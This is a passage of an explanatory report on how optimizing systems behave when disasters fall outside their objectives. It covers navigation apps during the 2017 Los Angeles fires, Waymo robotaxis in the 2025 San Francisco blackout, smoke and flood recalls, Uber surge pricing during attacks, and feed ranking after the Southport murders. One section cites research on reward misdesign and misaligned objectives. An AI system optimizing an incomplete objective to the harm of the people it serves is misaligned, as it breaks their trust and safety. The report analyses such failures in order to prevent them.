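# How optimizing systems should behave during disasters their objectives never anticipated

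## How an objective can leave a disaster out

An optimizing system is software that scores every available option and picks the one with the best score. The score measures the system's objective, the quantity its builders want to maximize or minimize. A navigation app scores routes by travel time. A ride-hailing service looks for the fare that balances the number of riders and drivers, and a news feed ranks posts by how likely people are to click on them. Similar programs assign couriers to orders, crews to flights and steering commands to driverless cars. Their builders chose these objectives with ordinary days in mind. Fires, attacks, blackouts and evacuations are rare, and the objectives often leave them out.

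Nearly every such objective is a proxy, something measurable that tracks what people want in ordinary conditions. People want to arrive unhurt and without much bother, but no one can measure that before the trip, so engineers substitute something they can measure. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) does this for a vehicle by translating "minimize time" into trip duration in seconds and "minimize collisions" into peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). An accelerometer can detect a crash this way, but it can't detect smoke.

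Even on a normal day, minimizing travel time only loosely fits how drivers choose routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a Google team found that drivers took exactly the predicted fastest route on 39 percent of trips. Hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised the match rate to 43 percent, and weights learned from drivers' own trips raised it to 50 percent.

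### A router beside a fire

Suppose a driver asks for a route across town just as a brush fire reaches the edge of a hillside suburb. The predicted time is 35 minutes on the highway, which is jammed, and 12 minutes on a residential street that runs along the burning slope. A router that minimizes predicted travel time picks the residential street. The software has no bug, and both predictions may be correct.

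The margin then grows as residents flee, traffic on the street thins out, and the estimate drops to, say, 9 minutes. According to *Where do speed estimates come from?*, a page on Wazeopedia, the wiki for map editors of the navigation app Waze, the app takes a rolling average of its users' speeds on a road, usually over five minutes, and blends it with averages from past weeks. Where it has no other data, it uses the speed limit. An abandoned street therefore gets an ordinary day's speed or the speed limit, and the router keeps choosing it until it has sent enough cars there to form a queue beside the fire.

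The obvious repair is a danger term. Let the score be predicted minutes plus a penalty for passing the fire, with the lowest score winning:

| Penalty for passing the fire | Highway | Street, at first | Street, after residents leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 35 | 22 | 19 |
| 25 minutes | 35 | 37 | 34 |
| 60 minutes | 35 | 72 | 69 |

The penalty must exceed 23 minutes to reverse the choice when the fire starts, and 26 minutes once the street has emptied. A 25-minute penalty would therefore work at first but fail later, when the danger is probably worse.

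Routers can already penalize undesirable routes. According to Wazeopedia, Waze adds anywhere from seconds to hours to routes with undesirable features, without changing the arrival time on the screen. Valhalla, an open-source router, similarly adds 300 seconds by default for a gate of unknown access and 450 for a private one. The penalty for the fire would have to exceed 1,380 seconds.

Some routers multiply by a risk term instead of adding one. *Resilient Routing* (2026), a design for delivery fleets, multiplies the length of each road by (1 + λ × risk), where λ sets how much risk matters. If the same formula is applied to minutes, and only 2 of the street's 12 minutes run beside the flames, the score is 10 + 2 × (1 + λ × risk). This passes 35 only when λ × risk exceeds 11.5, so a short stretch of deadly road needs a huge multiplier. *Resilient Routing* also measures risk as predicted congestion,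 and by that measure an evacuated street would be among the safest in the city.

One way to set the penalty is to put a dollar value on both the time saved and the risk of death, as governments do when they evaluate roads. Caltrans, California's transportation department, lists the federal value of an hour of personal travel as $21.80 in 2024 dollars, so 23 minutes are worth about $8.36. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of preventing one death at $13.7 million for the same year. At those values, saving 23 minutes is worthwhile only if the street adds less than about a 1-in-1.6-million chance of death. If the added risk is 1 in 10,000, the penalty should be almost 63 hours. These values come from ordinary travel and small risks, so they don't measure what an evacuee would pay. A jammed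 highway can also lie in a fire's path, and it would then need its own danger penalty. Even so, the break-even risk is so small that a very rough estimate of the danger would have been enough to justify turning the driver around.

Wazeopedia lists penalties for tolls, ferries, unpaved roads, difficult turns and pointless detours, which drivers complain about in a normal week, but it lists none for fire. Although the arithmetic would allow a fire penalty, it would be zero on every road on nearly every day of the year, so leaving it out doesn't worsen the results of any test that uses ordinary trips.

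Learning the weights from drivers doesn't obviously help. Google's team used two weeks of trips, 110 million of them for training, and described each road by features such as predicted duration, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. The method can correct mistakes that everyday driving exposes. In Nottingham, for example, it learned to ignore a "private property" marking on a road whose gate never closes. But none of the listed features changes when a hillside catches fire, so a model with those inputs cannot represent drivers' preference for avoiding flames, however strong it is.

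Objectives for driverless cars have had similar gaps, even for crashes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked nine published reward functions, the formulas that score a learning system's behaviour. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's estimate for a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17. These were research projects (one of them a racing game), so the result is weak evidence about cars on sale. The design process is more worrying, because all eight teams that described theirs had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the behaviour looked right, and a weight that looks right in testing may be badly wrong elsewhere.

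Instead of weighing the danger of a street, a router can forbid it. Waze already does this with closures, provided that someone enters them in the map. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes BEACON, an evacuation app whose router removes fire perimeters and evacuation areas from the map before it looks for a path. In preliminary tests with a fire in Colorado, BEACON's routes avoided every active fire area, while commercial routing services returned paths through areas that the team had asked them to exclude. The team gives no counts, so the tests show that such failures happen but not how often. The drawback of a hard limit is that the router finds no route if every way out crosses the perimeter, whereas a router that uses a penalty still picks the least bad road.

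The large apps have since added remedies. In June 2019, Google Maps began warning users of crises along a route and steering them around those crises where possible, according to Engadget's *Google Maps will navigate you away from crises* (2019). Waze now avoids evacuation zones that it has advance information about, even when a route through them is faster.

A better optimizer would not have fixed this omission. A crude router that always kept to main roads would have left the driver stuck on the highway, some distance from the flames, whereas finding the empty street near the fire took a good one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this, giving the exact conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective without limit makes outcomes arbitrarily bad by the standard of what people actually value. *Consequentialist Objectives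 and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related result for very capable agents. Under its conditions, random behaviour is safe and catastrophe results from the agent's competence. A route planner is very different from those agents, but the argument is similar.

### Terms for abnormal conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained on and those it now operates in. The pandemic caused a relatively slow shift. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to half in early 2020, and that Google responded by favouring traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones. Waze waits for a week of consistent summer-like traffic before it switches to its summer model. Both schedules are too slow for a fire that crosses a neighbourhood in an afternoon. Out-of-distribution detection,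 which flags inputs unlike those a model was trained on, is appealing here because it is fast.

Engineers specify in advance the conditions under which an automated vehicle is meant to work, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. These conditions are called its operational design domain. If a driverless car leaves that domain and cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Stopping on the shoulder usually qualifies. A car that stopped across the only road out of a burning suburb would also be in a stable, stopped state, but it would trap the people behind it.

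A system defers when it passes a decision to a person or another system instead of acting on its own output. A fallback is a simpler behaviour, chosen in advance, that the system uses when its normal optimization can no longer be trusted, such as keeping to roads that officials have confirmed open. The trigger is the measurement, official declaration or staff decision that switches the system into its emergency mode.

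Graceful degradation means giving up functions in planned steps instead of failing all at once. BEACON has several such steps. If no route can include a stop the user wants to make, the app drops the stop and tells the user. If it cannot retrieve earlier conversations, it continues without them. If it finds no safe route to any shelter, it stops offering routes and tells the user to call 911, which is both a fallback and a deferral.

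### Four ways of failing

The burning street is an omitted harm, one that the objective does not count. A system can make a terrible choice even when all its inputs are accurate. The remedy is to change the objective by adding a penalty or a prohibition.

If the fire is instead a mile away and police have blocked the street, no cars pass, and the router treats the empty street as free-flowing. This is a misread signal: data that mean one thing on ordinary days and another in a disaster. After the Los Angeles fires of December 2017, a city council motion blamed this kind of error for sending drivers into evacuated areas, MyNewsLA reported. Adding a danger term to the objective would not correct the error. The router needs a second source, such as a feed of official closures, that can overrule the traffic data. Better traffic data would not fix the omitted harm, because the street by the fire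 really is fast.

Overload is a failure in which requests or disruptions exceed what the system or its human helpers can process. During those 2017 fires, Waze had marked about 150 closed road segments but was still struggling to keep up with the flames, according to Carrier Management (2017). In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, driverless taxis' calls for remote help piled up. Deferring to a human is sensible when a single car can't resolve a situation, but it makes overload worse because every request lengthens the queue. Spare capacity helps, as does a fallback that needs no human attention.

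In the last kind, the system makes no error, but the public rejects its goal for as long as the emergency lasts. After an attack, a ride-hailing service raises fares until the number of people willing to pay matches the number of cars. Its designers intended this, but people trying to get away call it gouging. More sensors or a better forecast of demand won't settle the disagreement. Someone with the authority has to decide how to share out scarce rides and specify when the special rule begins and ends.

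A single disaster can produce all four failures, which makes diagnosis harder than these separate cases suggest. When a router sends cars to a fire, an engineer has to check whether it lacked a danger term, wrongly favored an empty road, or had a road closure waiting in a backlog, because fixing one of these problems leaves the others in place.

### The kinds of evidence

Incident reports show that a failure can happen, and often how. They can't show how often failures happen, because nobody reports the detours that go safely. Early accounts can also conflict. During the 2017 fires, Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) included both a report that police had advised against using the apps and a police spokesman's statement that police were only urging caution.

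Measurements of live systems cover far more trips, but nearly all of those trips take place on ordinary days, and a poorly chosen measure can mislead. California requires developers of driverless cars to report disengagements, which occur when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that critics fault miles per disengagement for ignoring how hard the driving was and how bad the averted outcome would have been. A nervous safety driver can worsen that figure by taking over often, even while preventing collisions.

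Theory gives exact conclusions from stated assumptions, but a real system may not satisfy them. Marklund and colleagues, for instance, assume an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible plan for its objective. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but only for the emergencies that the experimenters thought to include, as when BEACON's developers tested the breakdowns they had designed for.

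Simulations and drills can stage events too dangerous to try for real, but simulations rely on guesses about how drivers behave, and volunteers in a drill know there is no fire. Laws and company protocols establish who is supposed to do what. Waze's page on evacuation zones is good evidence of a policy, but only a timed record from a real fire would show how many cars enter a new zone before the map is updated.

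## Incident reports on navigation apps and driverless cars

### The Los Angeles fires of December 2017

On December 6, 2017, the Skirball fire closed Interstate 405 where it crosses the Sepulveda Pass in Los Angeles. More than 700 homes in Bel Air, a hillside neighbourhood beside the freeway, were under evacuation orders, according to Mashable's *LAPD says navigation apps steered people to neighborhoods on fire* (2017). The Creek fire forced evacuations in other parts of the city.

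That morning a USA Today reporter needed another way to the Getty Center, a museum just off the closed freeway. Waze suggested back streets through Bel Air, with a turn onto Bellagio Road. A police officer was turning drivers away there because the road led into the fire. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) reports that the app showed neither the closure nor the fire, and that it still gave no fire warning on Thursday.

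Drivers were complaining online by then. One wrote that Waze had suggested a route through a wildfire to save him eight minutes. Another found that Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps all still routed traffic along the closed freeway. A third had tried to report the closure, but Waze wouldn't accept the report from someone outside the area. That rule presumably keeps out false reports on ordinary days, but in a fire it also blocks reports from everyone who has sensibly stayed away.

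The usual explanation is that the apps rated evacuated streets as fast because they were empty. The Los Angeles Times reported that police had asked drivers to avoid the apps for this reason, and the city council motion cited the same error. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) called it only a possibility, and none of these accounts includes speeds or route scores from the apps. The reporter's detour could also have happened without this error. With the freeway shut, Bel Air's streets may have been the quickest way to the museum even at their normal speeds, and the app certainly lacked data showing that those streets were closed.

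Road closures were slow to reach the apps because people had to check them first. KPCC found that when officers in the field reported a closed road, the city's transportation department verified the report several times before it reached Waze. The department had no such arrangement with Google Maps, which picked up some alerts from Waze. Nobody sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone.

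Waze spokesperson Chelsea Russo told USA Today that on any given day the burning neighbourhoods would have shown as off limits within an hour or two. She said that staff had worked hard to update the maps on Wednesday afternoon, and that the police warning was based on that morning's information. By Thursday, Waze and the city had closed about 110 road segments by hand, and the app also listed 16 shelters. A delay of an hour or two is tolerable for roadworks, but in a wind-driven fire it leaves the map out of date. The case is partly one of overload, because streets became dangerous faster than people could verify and enter the closures.

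Paul Koretz, the councilman behind the motion, added that the diverted traffic had clogged streets that officials were trying to clear for residents and fire engines. He told City News Service that "a simple change in the program code" could prevent this, MyNewsLA reported. Waze's code could already avoid a closed road, but someone had to supply the zone's boundary quickly, in a form the software could use.

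Google had some of the missing information in another product. USA Today found that a web search for the fires brought up a Google Crisis Map with California's public fire data, while Google Maps offered routes nearby with no mention of a fire. A fire's outline doesn't show which streets are closed, but it would have been enough for a warning. Google Maps added wildfire boundaries and alerts for drivers approaching a blaze in August 2020.

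None of these accounts describes an injury on a route an app chose. They also omit how many drivers the apps sent towards the fires and how many they took safely around them.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

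Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. In some cases, though, the car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, then waits for the answer. The assistant gives advice but doesn't steer. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its blog post from the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

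Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, make it possible to reconstruct the day. Waymo (2026) submitted the first in January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) answered it in February, on behalf of the agency and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Source |
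|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals are already dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble. | Waymo |
| 2:20 | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it. | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| About 3:00 | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. | SFMTA |
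| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down. Some cars wait at dark intersections. | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. | SFMTA |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a building fire off Grant Avenue. The city messages robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and does so again at 5:37. | SFMTA |
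| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue and has stopped a fire unit. At 5:53 one of them is still on hold. | SFMTA |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its effort to park or recall the fleet. | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day. | SFMTA |

The filings differ about the early afternoon. Waymo reported no notable problems with its cars in the first hours, but one was in the way at the fire that caused the blackout. The city didn't explain why that car had stopped. It may have been reacting to the fire scene rather than a dark signal, in which case the afternoon's first known obstruction was unrelated to the later backlog.

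Much of the public argument about the blackout has been based on a miscount. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority's summary of a March hearing, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages involving only 829 cars, an average of just under two per car. The commission defines a stoppage as a halt of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, so one car can have several. A Waymo spokesperson made the same correction to The Voice of San Francisco.

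Waymo emphasized that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is compatible with the 1,593 stoppages, because a car that sat at a dark light for ten minutes and then drove across could count in both. Waymo said over 96 percent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself.

There were about 23 stoppages for every 100 crossings, but this isn't a failure rate, because the stoppages include waits at congested merges and behind other stationary cars. Waymo argues that only an expert review of each case could establish whether the car had needed help. The figure also leaves out waits shorter than two minutes. Even at two minutes each, the stoppages would add up to 53 hours. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

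Staff had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand at least 63 times, by SFCTA's count. This figure is an equally poor measure of harm, since it includes cars parked out of the way of traffic, while a single car delayed the ambulance for 40 minutes. The city's filing doesn't include the patient's outcome.

SFMTA's own records list 42 separate robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of these blocked transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency believes its staff recorded far fewer incidents than occurred because they were busy running the service. Even so, its records include at least four cases of first responders moving a car, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA also conceded that it's hard to separate the effects of stranded robotaxis from those of the blackout itself. Emergency calls of all kinds rose by about 40 percent that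 day, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis.

During the outage, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Six months earlier, during an emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times without an effective response, and the problem was addressed only after the mayor sent a text message.

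### Why the cars kept waiting

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble.

The timeline partly supports him. Waymo suspended rides almost an hour after requests surged and nearly three hours after it began recalling cars because of its own power problems. Suspension also takes time to clear the streets because cars already out still have to leave, and the city's reports peaked after the announcement. At the March hearing, Waymo attributed the delay to PG&E's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return and to its own protocol of letting riders finish their trips. That protocol is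 reasonable on an ordinary day, but during a blackout in which the city was telling people to stay home, it conflicted with the need to clear the streets. This part of the case therefore resembles the failures in which the public rejects a system's goal for the length of the emergency.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who has long worked on automated driving, put more of the blame on the design. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he returned to his proposal for a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition in SAE J3016, the industry standard that sorts automated driving into levels. A level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own, while a level 3 car depends on a person who is ready to take over. Smith argued that a robotaxi that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. If he is right, a shortage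 of remote assistants is a safety defect in the car as well as a staffing problem.

Smith also listed possible causes, which he labelled as speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' recommendations. Or a staff shortage might have caused delays, which the company then lengthened by managing its queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits this last explanation best, though it doesn't cover how the company ordered the queue.

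The order matters because robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If five cars stand in a line, answering the fourth car's request achieves nothing until the first has moved. A system that treats each car as independent can't account for this. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described the same chain reaction in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), saying that when the lead car doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

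The two diagnoses are compatible. The blackout mainly overloaded Waymo's remote assistants, and a local difficulty became a citywide one because every cautious car depended on the same people. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That can be enough on an ordinary day, when cars get confused at different times and places, but too few when hundreds of signals go dark together.

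Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, explained that it can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark intersections without confirmation from a human assistant (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the bottleneck by removing the human check when intersections are most chaotic. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often assistants used to tell a car to stay put, a number Waymo's filing doesn't include.

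### The Fourth of July gridlock

The next problem was an ordinary traffic jam, where a region-wide blackout mark is no help. On July 4, 2026, crowds came to see fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. The trouble occurred despite advance coordination, according to *Executive Director's Report* (Chang, 2026), a memo from the head of the county transportation authority.

*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end. KQED reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. The mayor said the cars were struggling with the crowds before the fireworks began, and by the end they were stuck in travel lanes with city shuttles trapped among them. Some ran out of battery and needed a tow. *Uber Is Blaming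 Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo confirmed this without giving a number.

It is uncertain how much of the jam Waymo caused. Uber wrote to the city's supervisors blaming obstructions by Waymo, its rival, and reported that at 9 p.m. 66 percent of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less, twice as bad as during the previous autumn's air show. That figure shows how severe the jam was, but not who caused it. The bridge was also closed, and more people had driven in than the city expected. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider keeping Waymos off the streets during major events, but even he called them one part of a "stew of bad things".

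The reason the cars stopped is also unclear. Many people nearby lost phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 that a robotaxi without a connection can't get help. He added that with only a few dozen assistants, 100 stuck cars would have to wait their turn anyway. These explanations call for different repairs, since doubling the staff would not have freed any cars if the network had failed. A third possibility is that the cars, like everyone else, had no room to move. All three are forms of overload. I am less confident about the cause here than in the blackout, because the public accounts don't include records of requests and response times.

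Waiting has a limit as a fallback, because a stopped car still uses power, and if its battery runs out, a tow truck has to come through the same jam to collect it. In a different kind of failure that night, a Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework. Nobody was hurt. ABC7's account doesn't establish whether the software failed to detect the firework, which would be a sensing fault, or detected it and kept driving, which would mean its objective left out that harm.

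### Smoke and floodwater

Two recalls from 2026 show that difference more clearly. On June 20, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox came upon thick smoke that hid an active fire scene in Las Vegas, Quartz (2026) reported. There were no cones around the scene, according to the recall papers quoted in Barmann's *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (2026). The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then backed out with remote guidance. First responders set out cones only afterwards, closing two of the three lanes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

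Zoox recalled the software on its entire fleet of 105 vehicles in July and issued an update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company's notice to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The affected software had been on public roads since April 23, about eight weeks before the incident.

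Of the four categories, misread signal is the closest match for the recall. A lane without cones or barriers is open on an ordinary day, but in the first minutes of a fire, they may be missing only because nobody has had time to close the lane. The match is imperfect because the recall concerns smoke that the software failed to detect at all, and no change to the objective would have helped with that.

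On April 20, 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected a flooded road, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might "slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads.

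In this case the sensors worked, but the response was too weak. That makes it an omitted harm, or at least a badly underweighted one, like a fire penalty set at 10 minutes when it should have been 23. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, which may be why the software favoured slowing down, but the recall notice gives no reason.

Weather warnings could also have triggered more cautious behavior. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo's interim remedy was a step toward this. It restricted the cars' access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. A restriction like this narrows the operational design domain. It rules out some trips on days when the road stays dry,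 but the car doesn't have to judge the depth of the water.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Pulling over in bad weather can also cause trouble. During a severe storm in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis stopped, as their safety rules required, but they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and a police officer had to intervene. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects this case and ten others from news stories, hearings and public records. In another of these cases, from 2026, a robotaxi standing in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin obstructed an ambulance crew.

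Tandon and colleagues conclude that the minimal risk condition protects the car from a collision but ignores how the stopped car affects everyone else. In this report's terms, obstruction is an omitted harm of the fallback itself. They propose making cars better at following gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters. That might have helped in Austin, where responders were present, but it would have done little for a car at an unattended dark intersection. Because they looked for cases in which stopping caused problems, we can't tell from their survey how often stopping was the right thing to do.

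In an open letter to developers dated July 8, 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and cones. He added, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" A car that can't handle them has what he called a functional insufficiency, meaning it lacks an ability the job requires.

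For a fleet in a large city, he is clearly right. San Francisco's fire department receives an average of 507 calls a day. Any one car may seldom meet a fire engine at work, but hundreds of cars driving all day will meet them regularly, so developers can collect examples and test against them. The letter's argument applies less easily to a blackout across a third of the city, which is much less common. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, would still apply it there. "This is not an edge case," she told Axios after the blackout, since California loses power all the time. A company can prepare for a rare event that is foreseeable, even if it has few chances to learn from one.

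In the letter, Morrison called for action but did not order it. Morrison named no company and promised meetings with developers by the end of the month. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the pattern, though it often does so for similar concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Morrison gave no count of incidents, so the letter is good evidence of what the regulator expects but weak evidence of how common the problem is.

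### How often the systems cope

Crash rates are available for driverless cars. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. Axios reported research that found a smaller advantage for crashes in general, from 35 percent fewer in San Francisco to 76 percent fewer in Phoenix. These comparisons are disputable, but they take into account the large amount of driving in which nothing went wrong.

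After the July gridlock, Waymo said it had successfully served the Super Bowl, World Cup games and the NBA All-Star Weekend. Those events should be considered too, because people who film stalled robotaxis have no reason to film the ones that keep moving. But Waymo's statement included no stoppage figures for the events, and the streets may never have jammed badly enough to test the cars.

The blackout comes closest to allowing an estimate of how often robotaxis interfere with emergency crews. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. on December 20, and its dispatch records show that a Waymo got in the way in three of them, or about one in 270. The true rate could be much higher, since most of those crews probably never came near a Waymo, and busy firefighters may not have recorded every obstruction. To get a useful rate, one would count only the calls in which a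 crew met a robotaxi, then compare robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets, some of whom must also have blocked a fire engine that night.

Most of the data for the first half of that calculation probably exists, because the city has the times and addresses of its emergency calls and Waymo logs its stoppages. But Waymo has claimed confidentiality for the detailed records it gives the state, so San Francisco can't see where the cars stopped or for how long.

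## Incident reports on fares, news feeds, deliveries and airline crews

Drivers stuck behind a stalled robotaxi can see the problem. When an emergency disrupts the software that sets fares or assigns flight crews, outsiders see only a price on a screen or a cancelled flight, and they have to infer what else happened from what customers, workers and companies choose to disclose.

### Fares during attacks and a hurricane

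On December 15, 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. People who wanted to leave the area opened the ride-hailing app Uber, and requests exceeded the supply of cars. Uber's software multiplied fares, as it does on any busy night, a practice the company calls surge pricing. Apostolidis (2014) reports in *How does Uber's surge pricing work* that fares during the siege quadrupled to a minimum of $100.

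Uber first defended the increase, tweeting during the siege that higher fares would encourage more drivers to come and pick people up. Critics called this "siege pricing". Within an hour of the tweet, Uber apologized and offered refunds, discounts and free rides.

The software had measured demand correctly. Fares in New York had reached eight times the standard rate on New Year's Eve in 2012, twice the Sydney multiplier, and it is impossible to tell a party from a siege by counting riders and cars. The staff who posted the defence presumably knew about the gunman, so better detection would not have changed Uber's first answer, which the company changed under public pressure.

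People had also accused Uber of gouging in 2012, when it doubled its fares in New York after Hurricane Sandy. According to *Uber NYC and the Sandy Surge* (Walk, 2012), it then charged riders the normal fare while still paying drivers the doubled rate, at a cost of $100,000 a day. Later it brought the doubled fare back but gave up its own share. The table applies these arrangements to a ride that normally costs $20, assuming that Uber keeps 20 percent.

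| Arrangement | Rider pays | Driver receives | Uber keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fare | $20 | $16 | $4 |
| Doubled fare | $40 | $32 | $8 |
| Normal fare, Uber covers the difference | $20 | $32 | −$12 |
| Doubled fare, no commission | $40 | $40 | $0 |

The subsidy keeps the drivers' incentive but gives riders no reason to wait, so cars go to whoever asks first. Giving up the commission addresses the objection to profiteering but not the objection to the price, because the rider still pays $40.

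Walk, a product manager at Google, guessed that Uber would respond by writing a disaster playbook that let local managers and headquarters declare an emergency. Apostolidis reports that after Sandy the company announced a cap on emergency prices but didn't apply it in Sydney. By then it had also agreed with New York's attorney general to follow the state's law on price gouging. Such a promise has no effect until someone acts on it, and in Sydney nobody did until after the outcry.

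Uber was quicker in the next two cases. In September 2016 a bomb injured dozens of people in the Chelsea neighbourhood of New York, and fares nearly doubled. Uber told Roberts (2016), in *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing*, that it had removed the increase in Chelsea almost immediately after learning of the explosion. Its public notice came well before the customer complaints that Roberts collected. Those customers may have been mistaken or describing earlier rides, so their complaints are poor evidence that Uber kept the increase in place.

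During the London Bridge attack of June 2017, a user posted that Uber was charging 2.1 times the normal fare. John (2017), in *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack*, reports that Uber suspended surge pricing at about 10:50 p.m., nearly an hour after the attack started, and made rides from the area free. Uber said it had acted as soon as it heard, which may be true, though the criticism of Uber may also be fair. Police killed the attackers within eight minutes of the first emergency call, so the attack was over long before Uber changed its fares.

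The multiplier might have served as an alarm. If requests suddenly jump in a few streets and no concert or match explains it, a member of staff has reason to check the news. Such an alarm would often be wrong, but checking takes little effort and could start before the company hears of an attack some other way.

Refunds help people who took a ride, but not those who saw a $100 fare, declined it and stayed near the siege. These accounts don't show how many people did that, or how many extra drivers the higher fares attracted. Uber's defence depends on the number of extra drivers, which researchers have tried to measure in calmer conditions.

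### False rumours after the Southport murders

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, in northwest England. Within hours, social media posts falsely described him as a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and some gave him an invented name. Police soon said the name was wrong and the suspect was born in the UK. Riots followed in several towns. Mobs attacked a mosque in Southport and tried to set fire to buildings housing asylum seekers.

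Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on the riots, examines ranking code that the social network X, formerly Twitter, published in March 2023. Each time someone opens the app, the software gathers up to about 1,500 candidate posts. For each post, a model predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

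score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

A reply has a weight of 13.5, which is 27 times the weight of a like. A reply that the post's author responds to has a weight of 75. The next table combines some of the published weights with invented probabilities for a rumour and a police statement that corrects it.

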